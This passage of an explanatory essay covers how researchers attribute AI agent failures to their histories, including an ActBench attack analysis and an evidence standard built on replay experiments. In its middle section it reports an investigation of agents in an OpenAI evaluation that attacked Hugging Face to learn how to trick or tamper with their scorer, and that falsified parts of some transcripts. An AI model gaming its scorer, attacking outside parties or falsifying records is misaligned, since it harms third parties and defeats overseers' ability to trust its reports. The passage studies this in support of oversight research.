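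Runs marked for losing track succeeded about half as often as runs without this mark. Chaduvula and colleagues write in their abstract that losing track "reduces success probability by 49%", but difficult tasks could make an agent both lose track and fail. Runs marked for incorrect tool use succeeded more often than the others, which doesn't show that using tools incorrectly helps. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions are mainly correlational. Their counts also need checking, since the percentages for the airline tasks imply 31 successes and the paper lists 28.

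Such totals can mislead, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found when they examined ActBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents. Responses from outside services delivered the malicious content in 84.9% of successful attacks, but the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label. The high share is therefore not evidence that agents trust these services too readily. After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, it was unclear from the data whether agents were more or less vulnerable to service responses than to local files.

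### What METR could say about motives

Investigators sometimes have to start with the logs because the event has already happened. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

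According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the investigators searched each agent's written reasoning to find out why it joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn about the scorer in order to trick or tamper with it. Others included finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining access to shared resources.

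The written reasoning was especially useful because the agents were wrong about the scorer. They thought it would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understood that OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. An investigator who looked only at the real scorer would have struggled to see why the agents worked so hard to deceive it. The record also contained reasoning from many separate runs, which supports a claim about common motives better than one agent's account would.

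METR nevertheless called its answers to the investigation's questions preliminary. An agent's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its action. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from their data, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Greenblatt describes the falsifications the investigators saw as easily noticed tests, so they probably didn't distort the overall picture much.

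One investigator, in a thread archived by The Code, claimed a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics. This modest claim about the group fits the evidence better than a confident claim about any one agent's motive would. A stronger test would restore some of the agents in an isolated copy of the system, tell half of them that the scorer doesn't check how they got their answers, and compare how many in each half still join a simulated attack. If far fewer of the agents who were told joined, the mistaken belief that the scorer does check would be part of the reason for the original attack.

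Even that wouldn't explain why the models were disposed to act on such a belief. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Researchers can't find this out by editing the agents' histories, because that leaves the model unchanged. They would have to examine the training or compare models trained in different ways.

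### A standard for claims about history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should provide one of two kinds of evidence:

1. An experiment on the case itself, which restores the run, removes, replaces or relabels the suspected part of the history, and lets the agent continue. If the replay isn't exact, the researcher repeats it enough times to separate the effect from chance.
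2. A cheaper method, such as an LLM that reads logs, which researchers have tested on a representative set of cases where they also ran the experiment. They should report how often it is right and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

Both would need measurements of how faithfully the replays restored the original state, since runs from the same snapshot can diverge. Few researchers could currently meet the standard. Two LLMs read Pakhomov and Nijkamp's summaries of 41 papers on agent failures, and at most three of the papers appeared to involve restoring a working intermediate state and continuing the same agent from it. This count is only a rough indication, because the papers came from a reading list rather than a systematic search and the LLMs read only the summaries.

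Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet applied the standard themselves, but they have designed an experiment, which nobody has run, to compare the effects of length, errors and the apparent source of the text, using eight versions of an agent's history. Each effect would call for a different repair. If errors mattered, developers could correct them before the agent continued. If the source mattered, they could change how the software labels messages, and if length mattered, they could shorten the history. The main part of the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points or more.

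The second kind of evidence allows log-based explanations, which don't require rerunning the agent. Many old runs have no saved state to restore, and some actions are too dangerous to repeat outside a sandbox. A complete log can also settle some questions without an experiment, such as whether the checker ever received the page's date. A long history allows far more edits than anyone could test, so a developer needs the log to decide which ones to try.

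A sensible compromise is to run the experiment on a sample of failures and use the results to test a log reader. Suppose the reader assigns 80% confidence to the claim that the word "verified" made a checker skip its check. Across many claims given that confidence, deleting the suspected text should change the agent's behaviour about 80% of the time. A reader that passed this test could then explain other failures without the experiment being run on each one.

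That result might not hold for another model. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic tests, when the copy came from a tool, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the wrong claim 3% of the time and GPT-4o rejected it 87% of the time. A log reader tested only on Llama's runs could easily give the wrong reason for GPT-4o's behaviour.
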